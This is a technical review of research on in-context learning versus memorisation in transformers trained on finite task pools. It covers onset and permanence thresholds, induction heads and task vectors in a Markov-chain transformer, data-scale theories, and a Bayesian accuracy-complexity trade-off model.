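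The law may not be an exact power law either. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), a network needed a + b/n passes through the data to reach 95% training accuracy on n images. The total number of image presentations is therefore an + b, which is nearly constant for small n and proportional to n for large n. With the values of a and b measured for random labels, this total rises about 20-fold between 500 and 50,000 images. A power law fitted to those two endpoints would have an exponent of about 0.65, even though the growth is eventually linear. The networks and the measure of time differ from those of Nguyen and Reddy, but the example shows that the exponent of 0.7 could be an average over a limited range.

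The claim that I_M(∞) is finite also involves some extrapolation. The integral converges only if c₁ keeps falling faster than roughly 1/t, and no finite run can confirm that it always will. This matters little for the observed threshold, because an extremely slow divergence would have no effect within an ordinary training run.

The mathematics assumes that the pool is much larger than the prompt and that the dot product of any two different items is zero. At d = 63, these dot products are typically about 0.13 in size. The approximation must fail for long enough prompts, and Nguyen and Reddy leave open how that length depends on d. The separation between recalling and copying may also be less clean in deeper networks, where the output of attention passes through further MLPs.

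The experiments show that learning speed can set the threshold in a network with enough room to memorise, but not that it sets every threshold. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in other cases. Their criterion allows for this, since a much smaller MLP could run out of room at a pool size where theirs did not.

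## Two thresholds in one transformer

Gibson and colleagues argue that each hypothesis explains a different threshold in their Markov-chain transformer. They attribute the onset threshold, M₁* (about 94 chains), to a race between memorising and generalising, and the permanence threshold, M₂* (about 7,000 chains), to a limit on how many chains the network can encode.

The evidence for M₁* is stronger than the evidence for M₂*, because the researchers could move M₁* by changing how fast parts of the network learned. They inferred M₂* from extrapolation and a simplified model.

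### Four behaviours

The transformer had two layers, each with one attention block and one MLP, and represented every state as a vector of 64 numbers, which gives it about 91,000 weights. Each chain had ten states. For each state, the researchers drew the ten next-state probabilities uniformly from all sets that add up to one. They trained the transformer for a million steps on sequences of 256 states, with pools of 8 to 1,024 chains. Every pool included all the chains in the smaller pools.

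They compared the network with four predictors that Park and colleagues had used to map the behaviour of such networks. Two are the memorising and generalising predictors described earlier, and the other two are cruder versions of them.

| Predictor | What it takes from the prompt | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Crude generalising | How often each state occurs | Uses these frequencies, whatever the current state |
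| Generalising | How often each state follows the current one | Uses these frequencies |
| Crude memorising | How often each state occurs | Identifies the chain, then uses its stored table |
| Memorising | How often each pair of neighbouring states occurs | Identifies the chain, then uses its stored table |

At every pool size, the network soon behaves like the crude generalising predictor. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then moves to crude memorising and gradually to full memorising, and it never predicts new chains well. With more chains, its loss stays on a plateau and then drops abruptly to that of the generalising predictor. The time of this drop doesn't depend on pool size, which is what the kinetic hypothesis assumes. If the pool is not too large, the network later drifts from generalising to memorising.

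The drift lowers the training loss because memorising needs much shorter prompts. With 128 chains, the memorising predictor comes close to its best performance after about 100 states. The generalising predictor needs about 10,000 states to perform comparably, far more than the 256 in a training sequence. Crude memorising needs about 1,000, and its performance worsens as the pool grows because more chains have similar state frequencies.

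### An induction head and a task vector

To find out how the network produces these behaviours, Gibson and colleagues tested the connections between its components. They replaced the vector passing along one connection with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then checked how well the network worked with only the important connections.

When the network generalises, it uses an induction head, a circuit that researchers first identified in large language models. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of the previous state. In the second layer, the current position attends to the positions whose stored state matches the current state, and averages the states there.

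Suppose the current state is 4, and the earlier 4s were followed by 7, 7 and 2. The second layer attends to those three positions and gives state 7 a weight of 2/3 and state 2 a weight of 1/3. The final MLP can convert these weights into the generalising predictor's estimates of 3/13 and 2/13. This circuit works for any chain because it doesn't need stored transition tables.

The memorising circuit also begins by retrieving the previous state. The first MLP then converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole prompt. The average is a task vector, a compact representation of the chain that produced the prompt. The second MLP combines it with the current state to make the prediction:

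task vector = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, task vector).

Here n is the number of states so far, sᵢ is the state at position i, and λ and ψ are the functions that the first and second MLPs compute.

The function λ has to be nonlinear. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain A and B equally often, but only the second contains the pairs AA and BB. If λ added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, averaging would preserve the state frequencies but lose the information about pairs. The memorising circuit therefore needs an MLP before the averaging step as well as after it.

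A swap experiment supports this account. The researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition table. They also used linear decoders to test what information the task vectors carried. For small enough pools, the vectors carried more information about which chain was likely than they would if they only summarized the pair frequencies.

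The traced memorising circuit is less complete for larger pools. Gibson and colleagues identified it in a network trained on 32 chains. When they kept only the circuit's connections in networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, performance was poor, and restoring single connections helped only a little. Swapping task vectors still worked, so these networks seem to follow the same general scheme, with extra connections that the traced circuit leaves out. This matters for M₂* because the simplified model behind it contains only the traced circuit.

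### A race at the first threshold

Gibson and colleagues explain M₁* with a simple model of two competing circuits. Let a be the probability that the generalising circuit gives to the state that actually comes next, and b the probability from the crude memorising circuit. The network mixes the two:

prediction = θa + (1 − θ)b,

where θ lies between 0 and 1. Training changes θ in proportion to a − b, so it favours whichever circuit currently predicts better. The training signal to the generalising circuit is proportional to θ, and the signal to the memorising circuit is proportional to 1 − θ. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for the memorising circuit, which then learns more slowly.

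If θ changes faster than the circuits, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have made better predictions. Because the induction head forms abruptly, intermediate cases should be rare near the threshold. Across 16 random seeds, networks almost always either formed a clear induction head or went on to memorise.

The researchers did not derive this mixture from the transformer, so the explanation depends on their interventions. The first slowed the formation of the induction head, and M₁* roughly doubled. For this intervention, they reduced the training signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal strength, without changing how the network computed its predictions, and allowed ten times as many training steps.

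This is good evidence for the kinetic hypothesis. A storage limit would not have moved, because the network's architecture, data and available solutions were unchanged. The result also rules out an explanation based only on the losses of the final solutions. In that explanation, the network switches to generalising when the pool becomes large enough that crude memorising has the higher loss, and slowing one circuit does not change that pool size. Gibson and colleagues did not predict how far the threshold should move, so only the direction of the shift tests their theory.

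The second intervention made memorising easier. The network learned an extra 64-number vector for every chain in the pool and received the matching vector with each sequence. It no longer had to infer the chain from the prompt, and M₁* rose about tenfold.

This larger shift is harder to interpret because the intervention changed more than speed. A chain's transition table contains 90 independent probabilities, so an extra vector of 64 trainable numbers per chain adds a lot of storage, and the total grows with the pool. The vector also identifies the chain, which makes memorised predictions more accurate, especially early in the prompt. The capacity hypothesis could therefore also predict a higher threshold. Separate checks did show that the extra vectors sped up crude memorising in small pools and did not affect the formation of the induction head in large pools. Slowing the induction head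 had little effect on crude memorising.

The transient range is further evidence that storage capacity doesn't set M₁*. With 128 chains, the network generalises first and memorises later, so it already had the capacity to store those chains when it began to generalise. It fails to memorise the whole pool only with about 256 chains or more.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. The tables of 94 chains contain 8,460 independent probabilities. If the network could store 0.785 bits per weight, as Song and Ye estimated for their transformers, it would have about 8.5 bits for each probability.

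### How long the induction head takes to form

The race also depends on how long the generalising circuit takes to form. Gibson and colleagues calculated this for a simplified transformer with no MLPs, trained on an unlimited supply of chains. They used the symmetry between the ten states to reduce its attention weights to a few numbers. The two most important are δ, which determines how strongly the first layer attends to the previous position, and β, which determines how strongly the second layer attends to matching positions.

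An induction head needs both β and δ to be large. The main benefit is proportional to their product βδ, which has zero slope when both are zero, so this term alone would not guide training towards the right solution. The same happens in Nguyen and Reddy's copying task with balanced labels.

In the Markov chains, two weak statistical patterns give β and δ a small push in the right direction.

For δ, the push comes from a slight tendency of random chains to return to a state after two steps. The probability of returning, averaged over the ten states, is 10.8%, compared with 10% in the long run, so the previous state is a slightly better guide to the next state than an arbitrary earlier one.

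The push on β arises because some states often follow the current state. At this stage the first layer still averages over all the positions so far. Where one of these states occurs, that average contains slightly more of the current state than usual, since the current state has often just appeared. This gives the second layer a weak signal about which positions to attend to. The effect at position i is proportional to 1/i, and adding it up over the prompt gives

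H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L, or about log L + 0.58.

Early in training, the two numbers then grow at roughly constant rates:

dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3L), dδ/dt ≈ F/(3L).

Here F is about 0.08 for ten states, and I measures how much the next state depends on the current one. Once β and δ are both around 1, the loss falls steeply and the induction head forms quickly. Because β grows faster and largely determines the timing, the formation time is proportional to L/H, or roughly L/log L.

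Doubling the context length from 256 to 512 should therefore make formation take about 1.8 times as long, slightly less than the factor of 2 in Nguyen and Reddy's task. This estimate assumes that the network predicts only the state after the full prompt. Transformers usually train autoregressively, predicting the next state at every position, and the shorter prompts at early positions provide a stronger training signal. The formation time is then about 2L/(log L)², which increases by a factor of about 1.6 when the context length doubles from 256 to 512.

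Gibson and colleagues confirmed the L/log L law in the simplified transformer and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. They also removed the push on δ by randomly replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, but δ now grew with the square of time because its growth depended on β.

The law fails with rotary position encoding (a common way of representing distances between positions), with the AdamW optimiser, and with small starting weights. The researchers measured M₁* and M₂* in a network that used both rotary encoding and AdamW, so its induction head may not follow the law. They also have no formula for how the time needed for crude memorising grows with the size of the pool. Nguyen and Reddy could predict how the threshold in their task grows with context length, but there is no such prediction for M₁*.

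*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts delay induction heads. It suggests that bursty data may help by bringing related items closer together, which shortens the effective context. If so, how quickly induction heads form would explain part of what Chan and colleagues observed.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation in batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form in language models, regardless of model size. If the same is true of the Markov-chain network, making it larger would change M₁* mainly by changing how fast it memorises.

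### Evidence for the second threshold

The estimate of about 7,000 chains comes from the delay between the formation of the induction head and the switch to memorising. Gibson and colleagues dated the switch from the point where the training loss fell below that of the generalising predictor, which a network can achieve only by memorising at least part of the pool. The curve they fitted was

delay ∝ (M₂* − M)⁻².

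According to this formula, the delay is 1.3 times as long with 1,024 chains as with 128, about 4 times as long with 3,500, and 47 times as long with 6,000. The steep rise that would distinguish a true divergence from ordinary rapid growth therefore appears only with several thousand chains, which also require the longest runs. If the delay grew exponentially instead, it would become impractically long but never infinite, and there would be no permanence threshold.

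The researchers obtained a second estimate by counting memorised chains. They counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on sequences from that chain was more than 0.001 below the generalising predictor's, a margin about the size of the random differences in networks trained on unlimited chains. In each pool, the memorised fraction rose during training and levelled off. The final fraction fell as the pool grew, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at a pool size of about 5,000 chains.

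The two estimates are reasonably close, but they come from the same kind of network, and each assumes a particular shape for a curve beyond the range where it is easy to measure. The second estimate also doesn't fit a simple cap on how many chains the network can store. A network with room for only 256 chains could still memorise 256 out of 5,000, or about 5%. For the memorised fraction to reach zero, a larger pool must interfere with the storage or retrieval of every chain. The network might, for example, spread its capacity so thinly that no single chain passes the test, or fail to tell so many chains apart.

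A capacity limit is plausible at this scale. The tables of 7,000 chains contain 630,000 independent probabilities, almost seven times the number of weights in the network. At 0.785 bits per weight, the network could store about 0.1 bits per probability. This calculation can't locate the threshold, because stored tables are useful if they improve on estimates from the prompt, even if they are inaccurate. Even at the end of a 256-state prompt, those estimates come from only about 26 earlier occurrences of the current state.

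### A simplified memorising circuit

To find what might set the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a model containing only the memorising circuit. The first MLP receives pairs of neighbouring states directly, the model averages that MLP's outputs into a task vector, and the second MLP combines this vector with the current state. The model has no attention, so it can't form an induction head. For each version, they searched for the largest pool on which the model could achieve a lower training loss than the generalising predictor.

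The depth of the first MLP barely affected this limit. The limit grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, as long as the vector had fewer than 100 numbers. Removing one of the second MLP's two hidden layers lowered the limit about tenfold, from between 1,000 and 10,000 chains to about 100. The researchers conclude that converting pairs of states into vectors is easy, and that the bottleneck is representing the chains in the task vector and retrieving their tables.

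The difficulty of telling chains apart could explain the exponential growth, because the number of clearly separate points that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A simple count of weights would not explain it, since enlarging the task vector adds weights only gradually. The strong effect of the second MLP suggests that retrieving the tables is also difficult.

The simplified model gives a limit of several thousand chains only when its second MLP has two hidden layers, but the full transformer's second MLP has one. With one hidden layer, the simplified model's limit is about 100 chains, roughly 70 times lower than the estimate of M₂*.

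Part of the gap may arise because the simplified model has no induction head. The full transformer can use its induction head for most chains and add stored information about a few, so even partial memory lowers its loss below the generalising predictor's. The simplified model has to predict every chain from the task vector, so it needs a much better memory to reach the same loss. The traced circuit may also omit connections that the full transformer uses to memorise larger pools.

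Each run of the simplified model lasted 400,000 steps, so a pool that the model would have memorised later counts as too large. The measured limit could therefore partly reflect slow learning, the explanation the experiments were meant to rule out. The experiments show that the size of the task vector and the depth of the second MLP strongly affect how many chains this circuit can handle within a fixed training time. They do not show that the full transformer has a limit at 7,000 chains, or that the limit would remain with unlimited training.

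The regression experiments offer some independent support for a permanence threshold, but the learning rate was falling in the longest runs of Raventós and colleagues, so it is unclear whether those models would eventually have returned to memorising. Changing the capacity of the full transformer would test M₂* more directly, for example by widening only the second MLP and checking whether the delay diverges at a larger pool size.

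### Task vectors can also generalise

The memorising circuit can generalise too if its task vector is large enough. With ten states there are 100 possible pairs, so a vector of about 100 numbers can hold the frequency of every pair in the prompt. The second MLP can then calculate the generalising predictor's answer from these frequencies. Gibson and colleagues trained the simplified model with task vectors of this size on very large pools, and its loss on new chains approached that of the generalising predictor.

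They found the same in the full transformer when they forced its second attention layer to average over the whole prompt, which prevents an induction head from forming. All four behaviours still appeared once the network's width exceeded about 100. A transformer can therefore learn to solve new tasks without an induction head, but it needs to be wider.

This affects how M₁* should be measured in other networks. At a width of 64, the test for an induction head agreed with a sharp drop in the loss on new chains. In a wider network, the same test could miss a model that generalises with task vectors.

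The four behaviours appeared in a range of variations of the architecture and the data, except in a one-layer transformer, which never learned to use pairs of states. But the values of 94 and 7,000 come from one configuration, with ten states and a width of 64. The ratio between them could be very different in other configurations, since training speed and network capacity can change independently.

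Gibson and colleagues point to a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Recent work has found that these models generalise early in training and memorise later. It has also found that they start memorising later when the dataset is larger, and that above a dataset size that depends on the model, they don't memorise even in long training runs.

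## Counting training data: when storing the tasks becomes possible

The capacity and kinetic hypotheses both assume that the training data are sufficient to identify the tasks. But a model has to estimate the tasks from a limited number of training sequences before it can store them, and the estimates may be too poor to use. Cagnetta and Christensen base their theory of the threshold on this limit. They argue that a model generalises when it has enough data to learn the general rule but too little to learn the tasks in the pool.

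They use the simple model from the first section, in which each task is a probability distribution over K tokens. The generalising predictor is the add-one rule, which gives a token seen c times in t draws the probability (c + 1)/(t + K). Each training sequence, which they call a document, has L tokens, and the model trains on n documents. The memorising predictor gives token a the probability

Σₘ γₘpₘ(a), with γₘ proportional to the product of pₘ(b)^c(b) over all tokens b.

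Here pₘ(a) is the probability of token a under task m, c(b) is the number of times token b has appeared so far, and the weights γₘ add up to one.

### What each predictor gains

The table gives the average loss per token, in nats, for one of the paper's main examples, which has K = 32, M = 512 and L = 128. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a predictor assigned to the actual next token.

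| Predictor | Average loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every token | 3.466 |
| Generalising (the add-one rule) | 3.234 |
| Memorising | 3.107 |
| One that knows the task in advance | 3.058 |

The first figure is log 32, and the last is the average entropy of a random task, 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32. The memorising predictor's loss is slightly higher than that because it has to identify the task, which adds at most log M, or 6.2 nats, over a whole document.

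The add-one rule has to estimate the task from nothing, which costs 22.4 nats per document. Cagnetta and Christensen derive its exact loss on a new task after t tokens:

log(t + K) − K/(t + K) × the average of (c + 1) log(c + 1),

where c is the count of any one token, averaged over random tasks and documents. With K = 32, the rule's advantage over equal probabilities is only 0.011 nats after one token, but reaches 0.317 after 128. Its average over the document is G = 0.232 nats, the gain from using the context.

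The memorising predictor is a further 0.126 nats ahead, which is the most that a model could gain by storing the pool.

### How much data it takes to store the pool

Each task has K probabilities that add up to one, so the pool contains M(K − 1) unknown numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate how well an ideal learner could estimate them. This learner makes the best possible use of n documents. It is given K, M and the distribution the tasks are drawn from, but not the tasks themselves.

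The ideal learner's loss exceeds the memorising predictor's because it is still uncertain about the tasks. Added up over one new document, the excess equals the information that this document provides about the pool. By a classical theorem, n documents provide about (D/2) log n nats of information about D unknown numbers. One more document therefore adds about D/(2n). Setting D = M(K − 1) and dividing by the L tokens in a document gives

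excess loss per token ≈ M(K − 1)/(2nL).

A more direct argument gives the same formula. Once the learner can tell which documents share a task, it has about nL/M tokens from each task. The add-one rule's excess loss after m tokens is about (K − 1)/(2m), and here m = nL/M.

The excess becomes small when the nL training tokens far outnumber the roughly MK unknowns. The data scale for storing the pool is therefore

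n_spec = MK/L,

or 128 documents in the example.

Cagnetta and Christensen prove the formula for a fixed pool as n goes to infinity, if the documents determine the tasks uniquely. Randomly drawn tasks are certain to meet this condition if M is at most K and documents have at least three tokens. If documents have at least five tokens, the condition holds for pools of up to K(K + 1)/2 tasks. For K = 32 that is 528 tasks, so the proof covers the example.

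After only 128 documents, however, a learner cannot have stored the pool, because only about 113 of the 512 tasks will have appeared. The formula also doesn't apply at that point. It gives an excess of 0.48 nats, but the ideal learner can do at least as well as the add-one rule, which is only 0.126 nats behind the memorising predictor. The formula falls to that value at about 490 documents, or roughly one per task. The benefit of storing the pool therefore builds up over several hundred documents, and n_spec gives only the order of magnitude of the number needed.

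### How much data it takes to learn the general rule

The ideal learner needs no training data to generalise. It knows the distribution of tasks, so its best prediction is the add-one rule from the start. A transformer has to discover that rule, so Cagnetta and Christensen use a different kind of learner to estimate when a transformer can do so.

Apart from the division that makes the probabilities add up to one, the add-one rule is linear in the counts. The second learner fits a general rule of this kind,

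prediction proportional to Ac + b,

where c is the list of counts, A is a K × K matrix and b is a vector of K numbers. The add-one rule is the special case in which A is the identity matrix and every entry of b is 1. The general form has K² + K − 1 free parameters, or 1,055 for K = 32.

Fitting about K² parameters to nL tokens adds roughly K²/(2nL) to the loss. With very few documents, this penalty is larger than the gain G, so equal probabilities would do better than the fitted rule. The penalty equals the gain at

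n_ICL = K²/(2LG).

In the example this is 1,024/(2 × 128 × 0.232), or about 17 documents. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula.

This estimate is less secure than the one for storing the pool. The penalty formula holds under standard conditions for a learner that fits this kind of rule to documents from new tasks. On documents from a finite pool, the best linear rule only approximates the add-one rule, though the approximation improves as M grows. Cagnetta and Christensen appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first, to argue that a transformer learns as though it were fitting such a matrix, but they do not prove it.

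The factor K² also depends on the assumption that the learner fits a separate number for every pair of tokens. A learner that treated all tokens alike would fit only a few numbers and could find the rule much sooner. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether K² is right for transformers.

### The resulting threshold

In-context learning comes first if n_ICL is smaller than n_spec, which requires

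M > K/(2G).

For K = 32 and L = 128, the threshold is about 69 tasks. With 512 tasks, in-context learning should appear at around 17 documents and begin to decline at around 128. With 5,120 tasks, it should also appear at around 17 documents but last until about 1,280. The range of n in which the model generalises therefore widens in proportion to M.

The figure of 69 is approximate, as are both data scales. Cagnetta and Christensen claim only that in-context learning comes first when M is much larger than K/(2G). In the terms used earlier, this is an onset threshold.

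The theory also partly explains why a model can learn the general rule even though the memorising predictor has the lowest loss on the pool's tasks. A learner can't use the memorising predictor until the data determine what the tasks are, and until then the general rule gives the lower loss, even on tasks from the pool.

When documents are long and K is large, G approaches 0.42 nats and the threshold approaches about 1.2K. This resembles the linear-attention threshold of Lu and colleagues, which equals the dimension of a task. The geometry is also similar. A weighted mixture of M stored distributions can vary in at most M − 1 directions, while the add-one rule's predictions vary in K − 1 directions, so a learner that follows the best predictor for its pool can reproduce the add-one rule only if M is at least K.

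When documents are much shorter than K tokens, G is about 0.19L/K and the threshold is about 2.6K²/L, so doubling the context length halves the threshold. But in Nguyen and Reddy's item–label task, the threshold grew with context length as L^1.41. The two results are compatible because each extra token in a document gives more evidence about the task, whereas each extra item in the labelling prompt makes the one useful item harder to find. The effect of context length on the threshold therefore depends on the kind of data.

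### Tests on transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen tested both scales on transformers with one attention layer and one MLP. They trained each network with repeated passes over a fixed set of n documents and kept the version with the lowest loss on fresh documents from the pool's tasks. Each point on their curves averages four runs, each with its own pool, documents and starting weights. The horizontal axis is the number of distinct documents, so the curves show the effect of more data rather than longer training.

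The first test measured the loss on the pool's tasks, rescaled so that a predictor that assigns equal probabilities scores 1 and the memorising predictor scores 0. The curves for twelve combinations of K and M lay far apart when plotted against n, but fell onto a single curve when plotted against nL/(MK). At large values of this ratio, the loss fell in inverse proportion to it, as the formula for the ideal learner predicts. In another test, with K = 128 and M = 16, the curves for documents of 128, 256 and 512 tokens also coincided.

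In a second test, the early improvement on new tasks did not depend on M, and the curves for different K and L coincided once the researchers divided the number of training tokens by K²/G. This is the best evidence for the factor K², which the theory only assumes.

Neither test involved fitted constants, because K, M and L determine all the rescaling. The agreement confirms how the two scales depend on K, M and L, but it is a weaker test of their numerical prefactors, because the curves would still coincide if an error affected them all equally.

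With K = 64 and L = 128, the networks also reached the two predicted extremes. A network trained on 32 tasks matched the memorising predictor on tasks from the pool, but on new tasks it did worse than predicting equal probabilities. A network trained on 8,192 tasks followed the add-one rule on both pool and new tasks.

For the early-improvement test, the researchers used the version of each network that did best on new tasks during training. The loss of these versions did not rise again around n_spec, whereas it does for versions chosen by their loss on the pool. Even networks with enough data to memorise therefore handled new tasks well at one stage of training. Stopping at that stage would preserve in-context learning, but identifying it requires test documents from outside the pool.

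Wurgaft and colleagues, whose fitted Bayesian account covers the same kind of data, predict that the training time before memorising grows faster than linearly with M. In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, the amount of data grows only linearly with M. The first quantity is measured in training steps and the second in distinct documents.

### A less efficient way to learn the pool

Spectral learning is an older statistical method for recovering the tasks behind such documents. It starts with a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs in the same document. If M is at most K, the table's main directions of variation give the space that the tasks span, and statistics on groups of three tokens then separate the individual tasks.

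These directions are hard to detect because they are weak. The strongest has a strength (an eigenvalue) of about 1/K, but it reflects only how common each token is overall. The others have strengths of about 1/(MK). With n independent pairs of tokens, the random error in the table is about 1/√(nK), which falls below 1/(MK) only when n exceeds roughly M²K. Pools larger than K, up to about K²/2 tasks, require statistics on groups of four tokens and about M²K² samples.

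Cagnetta and Christensen describe this comparison of signal and error as heuristic, though their simulations for M below K confirm the scale M²K. They count independent pairs or groups of tokens instead of whole documents, so only the growth with M is comparable. If the pool is ten times larger, spectral learning needs about a hundred times as much data, but the ideal learner needs only ten times as much.

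The transformers followed the ideal learner, so the point at which they began to memorise grew with M at about the same rate as the earliest point the data allowed. A learner that depended on pair statistics would keep generalising over a range of n that widened as M².

### Must in-context learning eventually disappear?

Cagnetta and Christensen claim that in-context learning must give way to memorising as the data grow, unless a limit on the model's parameters or training prevents it. They prove only that the memorising predictor is the best one for a fixed pool. Their claim also requires that the network can represent this predictor and that training finds it.

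The researchers designed their experiments to meet both conditions. They chose the network's width, learning rate and batch size separately for every setting, using wider networks for larger pools, and lengthened training until training longer stopped helping. The results therefore show what happens when the amount of data is the main constraint, so we can't infer from them what a network of fixed size would do.

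The benefit of memorising shrinks very slowly as the pool grows. In the example with K = 32 and L = 128, it falls from 0.126 nats per token with 512 tasks to 0.105 with 8,192, and it would not vanish until the pool held billions of tasks. A learner without constraints would therefore keep gaining from memorising. But the number of probabilities to store grows in proportion to M, so a network of fixed size would eventually run out of capacity to store them.

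The claim therefore does not conflict with the permanence threshold M₂* that Gibson and colleagues estimated at about 7,000 chains. A large enough network can store any pool, but a network of fixed size cannot store pools beyond some limit. Cagnetta and Christensen enlarged the network along with the pool, whereas Gibson and colleagues kept its width at 64. If M₂* is a capacity limit, it is one of the constraints Cagnetta and Christensen allow for.

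A lack of data is not a plausible cause of M₂*. Gibson and colleagues generated 128 new sequences of 256 states at every training step, or 32,768 observations. The 7,000 chains contain 630,000 independent probabilities, so about 20 steps provide one observation per probability. A run of a million steps provides about 50,000 observations per probability.

In-context learning can also be transient when training data is not scarce. A pool of 128 chains contains 11,520 probabilities, fewer than the number of observations in the first training step, yet the network generalised first and memorised later. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain why memorisation came later, though differences in learning speed can.

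The character-labelling experiments in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* provide some evidence that constraints matter. In-context learning still faded with 12,800 classes, but more slowly than with 1,600. A penalty on large weights appeared to prevent the fading. Copying from the prompt was enough to solve the training task, but the training loss kept falling as the model came to rely on stored labels, so the lower loss from memorising may have contributed to the fading.

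The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that models inevitably return to memorising. A pool of 2¹⁵ tasks in eight dimensions contains 262,144 numbers, and the base model was trained on about 2 billion examples, or about 7,800 for each number. If the same counting applies to regression, that was more than enough data to learn the pool. Yet above the threshold, more data moved the model closer to ridge regression.

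One of the two conditions must therefore have failed in those runs. Widening the base model did not raise its threshold, so the obstacle was probably in training, perhaps the falling learning rate, rather than in network size. Training at a constant learning rate, and widening the network as the pool grows, would test whether the return to memorising is only delayed.

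## Trading accuracy against complexity

The memorising predictor is more accurate on the pool's tasks, while the generalising predictor is simpler because it doesn't store them. Several researchers explain the threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In their account, training first produces the simpler predictor, then moves to the more accurate one as evidence for it builds up. The move comes later for larger pools because there are more tasks to store.

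### Mapping the competing solutions

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on pools of Markov chains and used two tests to map which solution the network used at each pool size and stage of training. In the first, they shuffled the prompt and measured how much the predictions changed, which shows whether the network uses the order of the states. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the pool's transition tables than to an equal number of random tables. Together, the tests distinguish the crude and full versions of memorising and generalising.

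They then modelled each network's output as a weighted average of the four predictors, fitting the weights separately at every pool size and training step. This average matched the network's output almost perfectly. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from the crude generalising predictor to the generalising one and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to the memorising one. Park and colleagues fitted the weights only on sequences from the pool, but the same weights predicted how the error on new chains fell and then rose again. They could reconstruct the pool's transition tables from the network's MLP after the network had returned to memorising, but not while it was generalising.

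The boundaries between these behaviours depended on the network and the data. Making the vectors four times as wide multiplied the number of chains needed for generalising by 16, to 1,024. With two states per chain instead of ten, the network almost never generalised, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state table has only two independent probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state table, so pools of two-state chains were much easier to store.

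### A formula for the weights

Fitted weights show which solution dominates but not why. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced them with a formula. Their approach, called rational analysis, comes from cognitive science and explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its data under limits on computation. They consider only two solutions:

output = p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalising prediction).

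Here p is the probability that a Bayesian learner would give to the memorising predictor after t training steps. Its log-odds are

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' average losses on the pool, K_mem and K_gen are their complexities in bits, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the trained networks. The first term is the evidence for memorising, and the second is a penalty for its complexity. p is 50% when the two terms are equal, 95% when the evidence exceeds the penalty by 3, and 5% when it falls short by 3.

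An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to the number of training steps, t. Networks use their data less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues assume a power law in which the loss at step t exceeds its final value by A/t^α. They sum this excess over training and use the total, which is proportional to t^(1−α), to estimate how many samples the network has effectively learned from. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence.

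The penalty comes from a bias towards simple solutions. In algorithmic information theory, a predictor's prior probability is about 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Because nobody can calculate K exactly, Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and stored numbers with four standard compressors and taking the smallest result. The memorising predictor's compressed file grows with each task added to the pool, while the generalising predictor's stays the same size.

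The exponent β, which converts program length into difficulty for a transformer, has a large effect. For a 50,000-bit file, β = 0.6 would reduce the exponent in the prior from 50,000 to about 660.

### What happens when the pool doubles

Memorising overtakes generalising when the evidence equals the penalty, at

t* = [penalty / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

The fitted constants vary between settings, so this example uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.6. It also assumes that the stored tasks make up nearly all of the memorising predictor's file. Doubling the task pool then doubles the file and multiplies the penalty by 2^0.6, or about 1.52.

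The loss advantage also shrinks slightly. In the earlier example with 32 tokens, 512 tasks and documents of 128 tokens, the memorising predictor's loss was lower by 0.126 nats per token. With 1,024 tasks, identifying the right one adds up to log 2, or 0.69 nats, to its loss per document, which lowers the advantage to about 0.121. The ratio of penalty to advantage becomes 1.58 times as large. Since evidence grows as the square root of t, the value of t at which memorising takes over is 1.58², or about 2.5, times as large.

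If memorising takes over after 40,000 steps in a model trained on 512 tasks, it takes over after about 100,000 steps in one trained on 1,024. A researcher who trained both models for 60,000 steps would find a threshold between 512 and 1,024 tasks, but its position would depend on the number of training steps. Doubling that number would raise the threshold by a factor of about 1.7.

Wurgaft and colleagues predict that t* grows faster than linearly with M. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because with β = 0.4 the same doubling would increase t* only 1.9-fold. The formula also has no permanence threshold. ΔL is positive for any finite pool, so t* is always finite, although it can be far longer than any practical run.

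### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings: runs of independent tokens, linear regression, and a version of the item–label task with noisy items. They trained transformers on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks, and varied the context length, the dimension and the width of the MLP. This gave 72 maps of behaviour, each covering 11 pool sizes and many training steps. For each of the three settings, they fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations and held out the rest.

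The table shows how well the formula matched the networks' predictions. The last column compares p with each network's relative distance, which is 0 if its output matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one.

| Test bed | Measure of fit to predictions | Average fit | Correlation of p with relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Item–label task | Agreement | 0.92 | 0.98 |
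| Independent tokens | Rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |

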